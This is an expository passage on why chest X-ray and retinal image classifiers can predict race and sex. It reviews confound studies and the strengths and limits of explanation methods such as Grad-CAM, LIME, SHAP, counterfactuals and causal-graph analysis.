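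The researchers trained networks on three large collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and one from Emory University. The AUC for identifying Black patients was between 0.94 and 0.99 on held-out images from the same collection. Unlike the COVID-19 networks, these did almost as well on the other collections, with AUCs from 0.96 to 0.98. Networks could also predict race from chest CT scans (AUC up to 0.96), X-rays of the neck (0.92) and hand (0.91), and mammograms (0.81).

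Gichoya and colleagues then tested possible explanations one at a time.

A model given only a patient's BMI had an AUC of 0.55, close to guessing. The image networks still reached 0.92 to 0.99 within groups of patients with similar BMIs. For mammograms, the AUC was 0.54 using breast density, 0.61 using density and age, and 0.81 using the images.

**Bone density.** Black patients have denser bones on average than white patients, and dense bone looks bright in an X-ray. The researchers cut off the brightness range at 60%, and the AUC for predicting race stayed at 0.96 for MIMIC-CXR and 0.94 for CheXpert. The test was crude because they had no way to check whether traces of bone remained.

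**Disease.** Some diseases are more common in some racial groups, so a network could use disease as a clue to race. But diagnoses alone predicted race with AUCs of only 0.61 and 0.57 in the two collections, and a model that combined disease with age, sex and body build reached only about 0.65. The networks reached 0.91 to 0.95 among patients whose X-rays showed no disease. However, the AUC dropped to 0.75 when the researchers trained a network on data with an equal distribution of diseases. It is unclear how much of that drop came from removing disease as a clue and how much from other changes in the training data.

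**Resolution and image quality.** The AUC stayed above 0.95 for images of 160 by 160 pixels or more, and was better than chance even at 4 by 4 pixels. Adding noise lowered it to 0.74–0.80, and blurring to 0.64–0.72.

**Filtered frequencies.** A filter can split an image into gradual changes in brightness (low frequencies) and fine edges and textures (high frequencies). The model predicted well from either part alone. With only the low frequencies, its performance held up until the images were badly degraded. With only the high frequencies, its performance stayed high even when the radiologists on the team could not tell that the image was an X-ray.

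**Image regions.** The researchers divided X-rays into a grid of nine squares. Removing any one square made little difference, and in most cases a single square worked almost as well as the whole image. Networks did better with the area outside the lungs than with the lungs alone, and best with the complete image. When the researchers covered the regions that heat maps had highlighted, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or higher.

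Race also remained predictable when the researchers used images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment. They could not isolate any feature responsible for the result, although they thought a combination of several might account for part of it.

### Image acquisition as a possible explanation

In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) gave a model only the number of pixels of each shade of grey in each of 298,827 chest X-rays. These counts don't record where the pixels are, so two X-rays that look completely different can have the same counts. The model still predicted self-reported race with an AUC of 0.77. This shows that overall brightness and contrast contain some information about race, but not why they do. The researchers point out that body build still affects the counts, since a larger body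 changes how much of the image is dark or light.

Brightness and contrast also depend on how hospital staff take an X-ray. Gichoya and colleagues assumed that hospitals in two of their collections followed the same procedures whatever a patient's race, but that now looks doubtful. Technicians can send the beam through the chest from back to front or from front to back, and they often use the front-to-back view when they X-ray inpatients with portable machines. If one racial group has front-to-back X-rays more often, the view becomes a clue to race.

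*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reviews the later evidence, including Lotter's (2024) finding that technical settings such as the view contribute substantially to the prediction of race. It also cites Wang and colleagues, who made race harder to detect by randomly altering the training images.

An expert panel arrived at a similar idea in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023). The researchers looked for visible properties associated with a classifier's predictions. More conspicuous bones were associated with a prediction that the patient was Black, while a larger upper lung volume and higher collarbones were associated with the opposite prediction. The panel suggested that the position of the collarbones might reflect the view from which the image was taken. They also considered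 an anatomical explanation, a curved upper spine, which is common in people with low bone density, but it predicted the opposite of what the researchers observed.

In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute the prediction of race to differences in how staff acquired the images, not to anatomy. Their evidence is fairly weak for such a strong conclusion. It comes from a system, also called RadDiff, that describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ. On comparisons with known answers, the system's top description scored only 47%. Even a correct description may not identify the difference that a classifier uses.

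Burns and colleagues have evidence that differences in how X-rays are acquired do not fully explain why a network can predict race from them. They trained a network on complete X-rays from a single make and model of scanner, taken at the same voltage and within a narrow range of exposures, and the AUC for race was still 0.99. This makes it unlikely that differences in machine, voltage or exposure are the main cause, although they did not separately control for the direction of the beam.

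The explanation may also differ between types of scan. In 2025, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* described networks that predicted race from moving MRI images of the heart. Their accuracy dropped almost to chance when the researchers cropped the images tightly around the heart. The information was therefore mostly in the surrounding area, whereas almost any part of a chest X-ray had been enough. As of 2026, researchers have good evidence that image acquisition contributes to the prediction of race from chest X-rays, but they cannot fully explain how the networks do it.

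### Encoding a trait and using it in a diagnosis

A network that diagnoses disease might rely on race without anyone intending it to. Gichoya and colleagues thought this was a serious risk, partly because they could also recover race from a network trained only to detect disease. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, object that even if someone can work out a trait from a network's internal numbers, the network may not use that trait to make a diagnosis.

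They illustrate this with coloured shapes described by two measurements, x₁ and x₂. Suppose the colour depends on x₁ + x₂ and the shape depends on x₁ − x₂. A classifier for colour needs both measurements, which are also enough to work out the shape. But the sum can be large or small whatever the difference is, so shape doesn't help decide the colour. If most blue objects are also circles, however, a classifier may use shape to decide the colour.

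The usual test for encoding does not distinguish these situations. A network like the one Glocker and colleagues used turns each X-ray into 1,024 numbers, and its last layer combines them into scores for disease. In the test, researchers keep the rest of the network fixed and train a new last layer to predict race from the same numbers. If the new layer can predict race, the numbers contain information about race, but the original last layer may give that information no weight.

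To show how little a positive result means, Glocker and colleagues ran the test on networks that had little or no opportunity to learn about race. One was trained only on X-rays of white patients, and another on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. A third had random weights and no training. The table shows the results for CheXpert.

| Network that produced the numbers | AUC for white patients | AUC for Asian patients | AUC for Black patients |
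|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease in all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease in white patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on everyday photographs did as well as the one trained to detect disease in all patients, so a positive test does not show that a diagnostic network has learned to recognise race. A 2024 study, *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction*, found something similar in mammograms. A network trained directly to predict race reached an AUC of 0.95, higher than the 0.81 in the 2022 study. Networks trained to measure breast density reached AUCs of 0.79 to 0.83, whether or not their training data included different racial groups.

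Glocker and colleagues next trained one network to predict disease, sex and race together. This didn't improve diagnosis, as it might have if race helped with it. The AUC for identifying X-rays without disease stayed about the same (0.86, compared with 0.87 before). The researchers then looked for the directions in which the network's internal numbers varied most from patient to patient. Sex corresponded mainly to the first direction, disease to the second, and race to the third and fourth. These directions are at right angles, so the information about race and disease was largely separate, like the sum and difference in the example with coloured shapes.

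Earlier researchers had reported that networks more often classified ill Black patients as healthy, and Glocker and colleagues found the same in MIMIC-CXR. With the same cut-off for everyone, the network labelled 25% of Black patients' abnormal X-rays "no finding", compared with 19% of white patients'. But the groups also differed in age and in how common disease was. After the researchers resampled the test images to even out these differences, the figures were 21% and 20%.

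Some differences remained after resampling. In CheXpert, the network detected fluid around the lungs in 72% of affected Black patients and 78% of affected white patients. Statistical tests also showed some small associations between race and the network's scores. Glocker and colleagues therefore concluded only that they had no strong evidence that the networks used race, and warned that their methods could miss weak effects.

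Other researchers are more worried. In a 2024 study described in MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues concluded that models do seem to use demographic traits as shortcuts. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* examined a newer, general-purpose model for chest X-rays. The model missed disease more often in Black, female and younger patients, and the gaps between groups were larger than in radiologists' diagnoses. It also encoded far more information about race than radiologists could recognise in the same images. Finding both the gaps and the encoded information in one model does not show that one causes the other, for the reasons Glocker and colleagues give.

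The largest recent comparison, *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026), tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers, one for each combination of nine networks and 13 findings. Within each of the two hospitals that recorded race, no classifier's AUC differed significantly between racial groups.

False alarms at a shared cut-off differed between racial groups. In one hospital, the difference was significant for 107 classifiers, with a median of 12 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. In the other, it was significant for 54 classifiers, with a median of 6. This can happen if one group's scores are higher overall. Hospitals could therefore reduce the gap by using a different cut-off for each group, without retraining the model.

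Lotfinia and colleagues found the same pattern with a network that had random weights, so the gap does not depend on a network having already learned to recognise race. The classifiers may still use race, because Glocker and colleagues had shown that even a network with random weights preserves some information about it, and a final layer trained on diagnoses could use that information.

Sutariya and Petersen tried to reduce racial information in X-rays by cropping them to a box around the lungs. They trained networks on MIMIC-CXR and used the same kind of test with a new last layer. On CheXpert images, cropping lowered the AUC for race from 0.62 to 0.59 and hardly affected diagnosis (0.74 in both cases). On MIMIC-CXR images, the AUC for race stayed at 0.64. Blacking out everything outside the lungs and a margin around them lowered the CheXpert AUC for race further, to 0.57, but also lowered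 the AUC for diagnosis to 0.70.

### Why ruling out causes does not identify one

The retina and X-ray studies establish that the images contain this information, because networks predicted sex and race for thousands of patients whose images were not used in training. They also show that specialists can overlook it for a very long time. Researchers have had less success finding the cause by elimination, because each test rules out a candidate only as researchers measured it. For example, BMI does not measure the shape of a chest, and a list of diagnoses does not show how ill a patient is.

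Elimination also works badly when many small causes act together. Suppose that twenty independent clues each follow a bell curve of the same width in both groups, and that each gives an AUC of only 0.65. Together they give an AUC of about 0.96, and removing any one of them lowers it only to about 0.95. A researcher who tested the clues one at a time would find that each predicted poorly by itself and that removing it barely affected the network's performance, and could wrongly dismiss all twenty.

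## What can explanation methods say about such a feature?

Researchers tested suspected causes one by one but did not find out what networks use to predict race from an X-ray. Another approach is to analyse the classifier itself. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* distinguishes transparent models, whose workings people can follow, from models that need a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. Such an explanation can be useful even if the model's inner workings stay obscure.

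Depending on the method, the main post-hoc explanations show which region of an image raised the score, which parts of the input were enough for the answer, how much each feature contributed, or what change would have produced another answer. All of them explain the model, and people need further knowledge to explain the pattern.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours an image according to how much each region contributed to the classifier's score. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) applied a common method, Grad-CAM, to chest X-rays. Their network reduces a 320-by-320-pixel X-ray to a 10-by-10 grid, with 1,024 numbers for each square. Each number measures how strongly a learned pattern is present there.

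Grad-CAM first weights each pattern by how much the score for a finding, such as fluid around the lungs, would rise if that pattern became slightly stronger. For each square, it multiplies the pattern strengths by their weights, adds the results and replaces negative totals with zero. It then stretches the grid over the X-ray as a heat map.

In this kind of network, the last layer averages each pattern over the whole grid and takes a weighted sum of those averages. So if we keep the negative totals, the average of the 100 squares is exactly the score minus a constant. Chapagai and colleagues point out that the map is therefore a rearrangement of the score and can't serve as an independent check on it.

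The map also shows only location, so a bright square, which covers 32 by 32 pixels, could be due to an edge, a texture or a shade of grey. If a classifier relied on a faint speckle across the whole photograph, as in the dog and cat example, the map would probably be about equally bright everywhere.

### Local surrogate models

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations"), which builds a surrogate for the neighbourhood of a single input. For a photograph, LIME divides the image into patches of similar pixels and makes many copies with a random selection of patches greyed out. It runs the classifier on every copy, then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the patches that remain. The fit minimises

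loss = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is an altered copy, f(z) is the classifier's output for it, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which patches are present. The surrogate's prediction, g(z′), is the sum of the weights of the patches that are present. The factor π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original, so the surrogate has to be most accurate for those copies. LIME also limits how many patches have a weight, so that people can understand the result.

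Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a photograph of an acoustic guitar that Google's Inception network had labelled "electric guitar". The patches with the most weight covered the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have. They also used LIME on a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from those about atheism, with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. Some of the most important words were "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which came from the headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

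LIME can only describe a classifier in terms of the pieces someone has chosen. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No list of present and absent patches can explain that label, because the tone is in all of them. The same limitation applies to overall brightness and contrast, which carry some information about race in X-rays.

The same three researchers later proposed anchors, which are short rules that are enough to keep a model's output the same for similar inputs. For a classifier that decides on loans, an anchor might be "income below £20,000 and two missed payments". The rule qualifies if the classifier still refuses the loan in at least 95% of cases when the method randomly varies everything else about the applicant. Unlike LIME's weights, an anchor includes the conditions under which it applies. But an anchor can be as puzzling as any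 other rule, since "mostly eats bananas" could be a perfect anchor for showing somebody an advertisement for sandals.

### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the winnings of a team among its players. The players join one at a time, and each receives whatever the winnings rise by when they join. Since this depends on the order, each player's final share is the average over all possible orders. To explain a prediction, researchers treat the features as players and divide up the difference between the output for this input and the average output. SHAP is the best-known software for this. The credit for feature i is

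φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)]

where S is the set of features that joined before i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known.

The difficulty is what to assume about the features outside S. The conditional version fills them in with values that occur with the known features' values in the data. The interventional version draws them from their overall distribution, regardless of the known features' values.

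*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how much this matters with a small example. Two features always have the same value, which is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The model uses only the first: f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Suppose we want to explain its output when both features are 1.

| Known features | Expected output, conditional version | Expected output, interventional version |
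|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only in the third row. If we learn that the second feature is 1, we can infer that the first is also 1, so the expected output is 1 in the conditional version. The interventional version draws the first feature at random, so the expected output stays at 0.5.

The two features can be added in either order. In the conditional version, whichever feature is added earlier raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, and the other adds nothing, so each feature's credit is (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25. In the interventional version, the first feature adds 0.5 in both orders and the second adds 0, so their credits are 0.5 and 0. In both versions, the credits sum to 0.5, the difference between the output of 1 and the average of 0.5.

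*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the interventional version as measuring how the prediction would change if somebody forced the feature to take a different value. It describes the conditional version as measuring how the expected prediction changes once we observe the feature. Janzing and colleagues consider only the interventional version correct, because a feature that the model never uses cannot have caused its output. They stress that their argument concerns causes inside the computer and requires no assumption about what causes what in the world.

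In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) think the choice between the interventional and conditional versions depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict whether people would die within five years, using data on 25,535 people but leaving out BMI. The interventional version gave BMI no credit. The conditional version gave it some, because BMI correlates with features the model did use, such as waist circumference. Crediting BMI would mislead a person who wanted to know which features the model uses, but it could help an auditor check whether a model indirectly depends on a trait its developers excluded.

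They found a similar split in two other experiments. With a model of loan defaults, they changed each applicant's top-ranked features to average values. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking, since the conditional ranking included features that had little or no effect on the output. They then simulated a response to a cancer drug that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. A sparse model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. The conditional version restored some credit to the dropped genes, and its ranking recovered more of the 40.

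The interventional version has its own drawback, which is that it runs the model on combinations of feature values that never occur. In the example with two equal features, it needs the model's output when one is 1 and the other is 0. A complicated model may give strange outputs in such a case because nothing in its training data resembled it.

Neither version finds causes in the world. Suppose that all smokers and only smokers carry matches, and that a classifier for lung cancer uses only whether a person carries matches. The interventional version gives the matches all the credit, which is correct about the classifier. The conditional version divides the credit equally between matches and smoking, although only smoking causes cancer. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) introduced a third version, which accounts for how the features influence one another. However, users have to supply that causal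 knowledge, which they lack for an unexplained predictive feature.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation usually gives the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. Suppose a school used Laura's equation from the first section to admit students with a predicted mathematics grade of at least 12. The school rejects a student with a Portuguese grade of 12.55, whose predicted mathematics grade is 10.46. The counterfactual is a Portuguese grade of 14.55, because two more points in Portuguese raise the prediction by 1.54, to 12.

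Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) observe in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* that methods that search for the smallest change often treat features as independent. Real features are rarely independent, and a student who had scored two points higher in Portuguese would probably have differed in other ways too.

With images, the smallest change is often one that people can't interpret. Sani and colleagues considered using such changes to explain a classifier of birds, but the altered pixels would not generally have matched anything in a bird's anatomy. Adversarial examples are the extreme case, since nobody can see the change at all. (Researchers can also generate counterfactual images with larger, visible changes.)

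The most informative counterfactuals often come from someone testing a suspicion. Sani and colleagues recount how users of Google's image-labelling service found that it had labelled a photograph of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer as "gun". When someone crudely recoloured the skin light beige, the label changed to "monocular". The edit showed that skin colour affected the label, which a heat map over the hand could not have shown.

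### Huskies and wolves

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations help people notice a faulty classifier. To make one, they trained a classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's appearance.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Each saw ten photographs and the classifier's label for each. Eight labels were right, but the classifier had labelled a wolf without snow "husky" and a husky in snow "wolf". The researchers asked whether the students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted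 the snow, and answered the same questions again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the faulty classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The study was small and had no comparison group that saw the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from the second look. Still, a rise from 12 to 25 is large, and it is easy to see how the explanations helped. The students already knew that the background doesn't determine whether an animal is a wolf, so once LIME showed them that the classifier relied on snow, they could judge that it shouldn't.

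Ribeiro and colleagues also write that people can use prior knowledge of a subject to accept or reject a prediction, and another of their experiments relied on this. They recruited people online who were not experts in machine learning and showed them explanations from two versions of the newsgroup classifier. One version had learned from the original posts, and the other from posts without many of the misleading words. The first was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages from elsewhere (57.3% against 69.0%). Most participants correctly picked the second. They needed only a basic knowledge of religion to see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism.

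### When nobody knows whether the feature is relevant

If the same experiment used two kinds of cell that the students had never heard of, and the explanations highlighted a bright rim around one kind, the students would learn that the classifier relies on the rim. They would not know whether the rim is a property of that kind of cell or comes from the way a technician stained the slides, so they would have no reason to trust the classifier more or less.

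Poplin and colleagues' heat maps of retinal photographs highlighted the optic disc, but eye doctors knew nothing that could confirm the finding or cast doubt on it. The maps would look much the same whether the relevant difference was in the disc's anatomy or in how the disc appeared in the photographs.

A related problem arises when a classifier relies on an artefact that nobody has thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, deliberately trained faulty models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. In one case, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty. Other models learned from a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty only if adding the artefact to an image switched the model's answer to the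 associated category more than 85% of the time.

Saliency maps could reveal a tag or stripes when the researchers knew which artefact to look for, but they were less effective for blur. The maps also highlighted the artefact for models that did not rely on it. When the researchers compared the models using only images without the artefact, the explanations did not reliably reveal which model was faulty. A user in a hospital could easily be in that situation, not knowing that the tags matter and so having no reason to look for images with them.

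Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned one group about possible artefacts but not the other. Some participants saw saliency maps, some saw the training images that had most influenced an answer, and some saw scores for how strongly named concepts, such as stripes, affected the output. A control group saw only the predictions. None of the explanations helped people who had not been warned. Among those who had been, only the concept scores showed evidence of a benefit, and only for visible artefacts.

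Other researchers are more optimistic. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure and argues that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown artefacts. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) summarizes saliency maps from many images by image part. The summaries revealed shortcuts even when only a small fraction of the images contained them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) notes that audits with explanation methods have repeatedly exposed hidden faults in accurate models. Summaries of saliency maps probably make it easier to notice that a classifier depends on an odd part of the image. But someone still has to judge that it is odd, and a summary by image part is of little use for a pattern that covers the whole image.

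### A causal graph of the model's output

A feature can correlate with a classifier's output without influencing it. For example, a bird's wing shape and wing pattern may both correlate with the output "sparrow", although the network responds to only one of them. LIME and SHAP would highlight the wing whichever one the network responds to. Sani and colleagues proposed a method that can sometimes identify which one influences the output.

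Sani and colleagues start with images that people have annotated with named features, such as wing shape, and record the classifier's output for each image. An existing algorithm, FCI, then looks for a causal graph, a diagram of what influences what, that fits the annotations and outputs. FCI begins by linking every pair of variables. It removes a link if the two variables are statistically unrelated, either overall or among images that are alike in some of the other features. It then works out the direction of as many of the remaining links as it can. Sani and colleagues also tell FCI that the classifier's output cannot change what is in the image.

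| Link in the graph | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Feature → output | The feature influences the output |
| Feature ↔ output | The feature doesn't influence the output, but something unmeasured influences both |
| Feature ○→ output | The feature influences the output, something unmeasured influences both, or both are true |
| No link | The feature and the output are unrelated once some of the other features are the same |

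A simulation by Sani and colleagues shows how one can learn about causes from correlations alone. They generated 5,000 noisy images containing horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and rectangles. Only vertical bars and circles made the target category more likely. Rectangles had no effect on it, but they appeared more often in images with a circle or a horizontal bar, so they correlated with the category. A neural network learned to predict the category with 81% accuracy. The researchers then ran FCI on data that left out the circles, as if no annotator had thought of them.

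FCI correctly marked vertical bars as a possible cause of the output and ruled out rectangles as a cause, attributing their correlation with the output to an unmeasured common cause. Horizontal bars make this inference possible because they make rectangles more likely. If rectangles influenced the output, horizontal bars would correlate with it too, even among images with the same vertical bars, but in this set-up they don't. The correlation between rectangles and the output must therefore come from something that influences both, which was the missing circle. This reasoning assumes that two influences don't exactly cancel out.

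Sani and colleagues also tried the method on real images. For a network that sorted birds into nine groups with 87% accuracy, the method most consistently identified wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape, out of 26 features, as causes or possible causes. For a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays, it most consistently identified collapsed lung tissue, fluid around the lungs and "infiltration", a radiologist's term for hazy areas. The researchers found this reassuring because doctors associate all three with pneumonia.

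The X-ray result is weaker than it looks. It comes from only 239 images, and the researchers chose the healthy ones from X-rays with no reported findings. All the annotated findings were therefore in the pneumonia group, so a network that merely detected that something was wrong with the lungs could have produced a similar graph.

The method requires only the classifier's outputs, so an auditor can use it on a model that a company keeps secret. Its main limitation for unexplained features is that somebody must first name and annotate the candidates, and no such list exists for sex in retinal photographs. A double-headed arrow can show that something is missing from the list, as it did with the circles, but not what is missing. An arrow from a feature to the output describes only the model. The method would also have drawn one from the side markers on the COVID-19 X-rays, which are not signs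 of the disease.

### Do the explanations match the model?

Recent tests give reasons to doubt that an explanation correctly describes what the model uses, as we have mostly assumed so far. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) added a translucent watermark to photographs of cats and dogs. In one training set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it was a useful clue. In a second set, half of each had it, which made it uninformative. A third set had no watermarks. The researchers trained networks on each set and applied five attribution methods, which give every pixel an importance score. They compared the scores for test images with and without the watermark.

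The networks had clearly learned different things. Those that could use the watermark as a clue had an AUC of 0.92 on similar images, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in images of cats and dogs. The networks from the second set scored 0.89 on those images. However, the importance scores hardly reflected this difference. Pixels in a watermarked area typically received about twice the average importance whichever set the network had learned from. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in its importance, depending on the method, while whether it had been a clue in training explained at most 3%.

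The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which uses no information about any network. Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods mainly respond to the parts of an image that stand out. If so, some of the methods' well-known successes may have been partly luck, because the shortcut happened to be bright or sharp-edged.

Watermarks received the highest importance scores in the networks trained without them, but they did affect those networks, whose AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test images had one. The high scores may therefore be correct in the sense that the output depends on those pixels, even though the networks never learned to use them as evidence for a category. This argument is weaker for the second set of networks, which performed about equally well with and without watermarks.

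Chapagai and colleagues tested a more practical use of saliency maps, which is to warn doctors that a particular answer is wrong. They trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. When radiologists marked the most typical point of a finding, it fell inside a reference outline 89% of the time. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map did so 58% of the time for one network and 38% for the other. (A miss does not prove that the map is wrong, because the network may really have relied on something outside the outline.)

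The researchers then tested whether how strongly each map was concentrated on the chest could separate correct alarms from false ones. At the training hospital, this gave an AUC of 0.48 for one network and 0.52 for the other, about the same as guessing. The distance between the network's score and its cut-off did better, at 0.65 and 0.66. Adding the maps to a detector that already used the network's confidence raised its AUC by at most 0.011. For one network, after allowing for confidence, a more concentrated map went with slightly more false alarms at the training hospital but fewer in Hanoi, so adding the maps to a detector tuned at the training hospital made it worse in Hanoi.

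These maps had passed a common check on whether explanations depend on the model. When Chapagai and colleagues replaced the last layer's weights with random numbers, the new maps looked almost nothing like the old ones. But both correct and false alarms usually came from patterns inside the chest. So a map can depend on what the network learned and still not show whether the answer is right.

Shapley values have been less reliable about the direction of an effect than about its size. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 features inside a language model with the effect of changing each feature directly. A sparse autoencoder, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into parts, had extracted the features. The correlation was 0.26 to 0.28 for the size of the effect and was not significant for its direction.

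*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a mathematical reason to expect this kind of trouble. It proves that, for flexible models such as neural networks, some methods can do no better than random guessing at showing whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output, or whether the output responds to the feature at all. The result applies to methods whose credits always sum to the output minus the average output, and which treat a feature that acts separately from the others as if it were alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a blank input to the real one.

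A model with a single feature shows why. That feature must receive all the credit, which equals the model's output minus its average output. Suppose two models both have an output of 0.8 for this input and an average output of 0.5. The credit is 0.3 in both, but one model's output may be rising at that point while the other's is falling, so the credit can't distinguish them. The theorem concerns what a user can guarantee without further assumptions, so the methods may still work well for particular models, as they do for linear ones.

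Tests of explanations are hard to design. Researchers often remove the pixels that a map highlights and check whether the output changes. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) warns that the result depends on choices such as the size of the removed pieces and what replaces them. A network may respond to a grey square because its training X-rays contained none, rather than because the square hides anything important.

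Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out about the model, then running it many times on inputs altered to test that. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee did this with the side markers on X-rays, but they could do so only because they had already noticed the markers.

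## How can an unfamiliar feature be named and tested?

A network can predict sex from retinal photographs by responding to something nobody has noticed. Before researchers can test such a feature, they have to describe it in a way that other people can check, such as "men's vessels have more branches".

A description of an unfamiliar feature can be wrong about whether the feature is associated with the category or about whether the classifier uses it. Researchers can check the first by measuring the feature in new photographs, and the second by changing the feature in an image and running the classifier again. A feature can pass either test and fail the other, but most studies include only one.

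### Measuring the retina by hand

One approach is to ignore the network and measure everything people already know how to measure. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, used retinal photographs of 112 healthy young volunteers in Japan, 76 men and 36 women. They measured how oval the optic disc was, how the main arteries curved, and the angles at which arteries and veins left the disc. They also recorded the average red, green and blue brightness (R, G and B) in eight small circles around the disc, and calculated an index of redness for each circle:

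redness = R / (R + G + B)

In the circle on the side nearest the fovea, the index averaged 0.52 for men and 0.49 for women. The upper artery on that side left the disc at 64° from the horizontal in men and 58° in women, so it ran closer to the fovea in women.

Yamashita and colleagues combined the measurements in a logistic regression, which gives each one a weight and converts the total into a probability. To test it, they left out one volunteer at a time, fitted the weights to the other 111 and predicted the sex of the one left out. The AUC was 0.78. No single measurement stood out, and they think this is why people had never noticed the difference.

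They could also suggest an anatomical reason for each difference, which is hard to do for a network's internal numbers. Earlier studies had found that men have a thinner choroid, the layer of blood vessels behind the retina, so its large vessels would show through more clearly and make the photograph redder. Other studies had found that women's eyes are shaped more like a rugby ball, which would bring the arteries closer to the fovea. These reasons are plausible, but the study didn't test them.

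Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues object in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* that Yamashita's team compared about 40 measurements (39 in the published table) in the same photographs without correcting for the number of comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about two of the 39 would pass by chance even if men's and women's retinas were identical. 25 passed, although many measure neighbouring patches of colour and would tend to pass or fail together. If we apply a strict correction by dividing the threshold by 39, ten differences remain, all in colour. The artery angle no longer passes, so the case for it depends on other studies.

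### Getting hypotheses from a network

Vessel angles also appear in a reply to Yamashita's paper, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020). Dieck and colleagues trained a network to identify sex from UK Biobank photographs, which it did with 82.9% accuracy. They then moved a grey square across each of 120 photographs and recorded how the network's output changed at each position. Covering the area around the optic disc had a strong effect in 80% of the photographs, and covering the centre of the macula (the area around the fovea) had a strong effect in about half.

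Guided by these maps, the researchers drew boxes around the disc and the fovea in 15,000 photographs, but neither the sizes of the boxes nor the distance between them separated men from women well. They then looked through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly with a high score, and noticed the angles between the vessels that leave the disc. They measured these angles and found a significant correlation with sex.

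Dieck and colleagues also used the network to reject the hypothesis that it relied on a patchy arrangement of light-sensitive cells, which women might have and men lack. The patchiness could arise because one of the two X chromosomes in each of a woman's cells switches off at random. People with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome, so they can't have this patchiness. A network that relied on it should have classified them as male, but the network classified 33 of 36 as female.

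The team did not find Yamashita's colour difference, probably because they had evened out the colours before training. Their network still made fairly good predictions, so colour isn't necessary for them. But a network trained on the raw photographs gave rather different answers, which suggests that colour carries some information.

In 2023 Delavari and colleagues turned this kind of investigation into a four-phase procedure. Crucially, they tested their hypotheses on different photographs from the ones they had used to form them.

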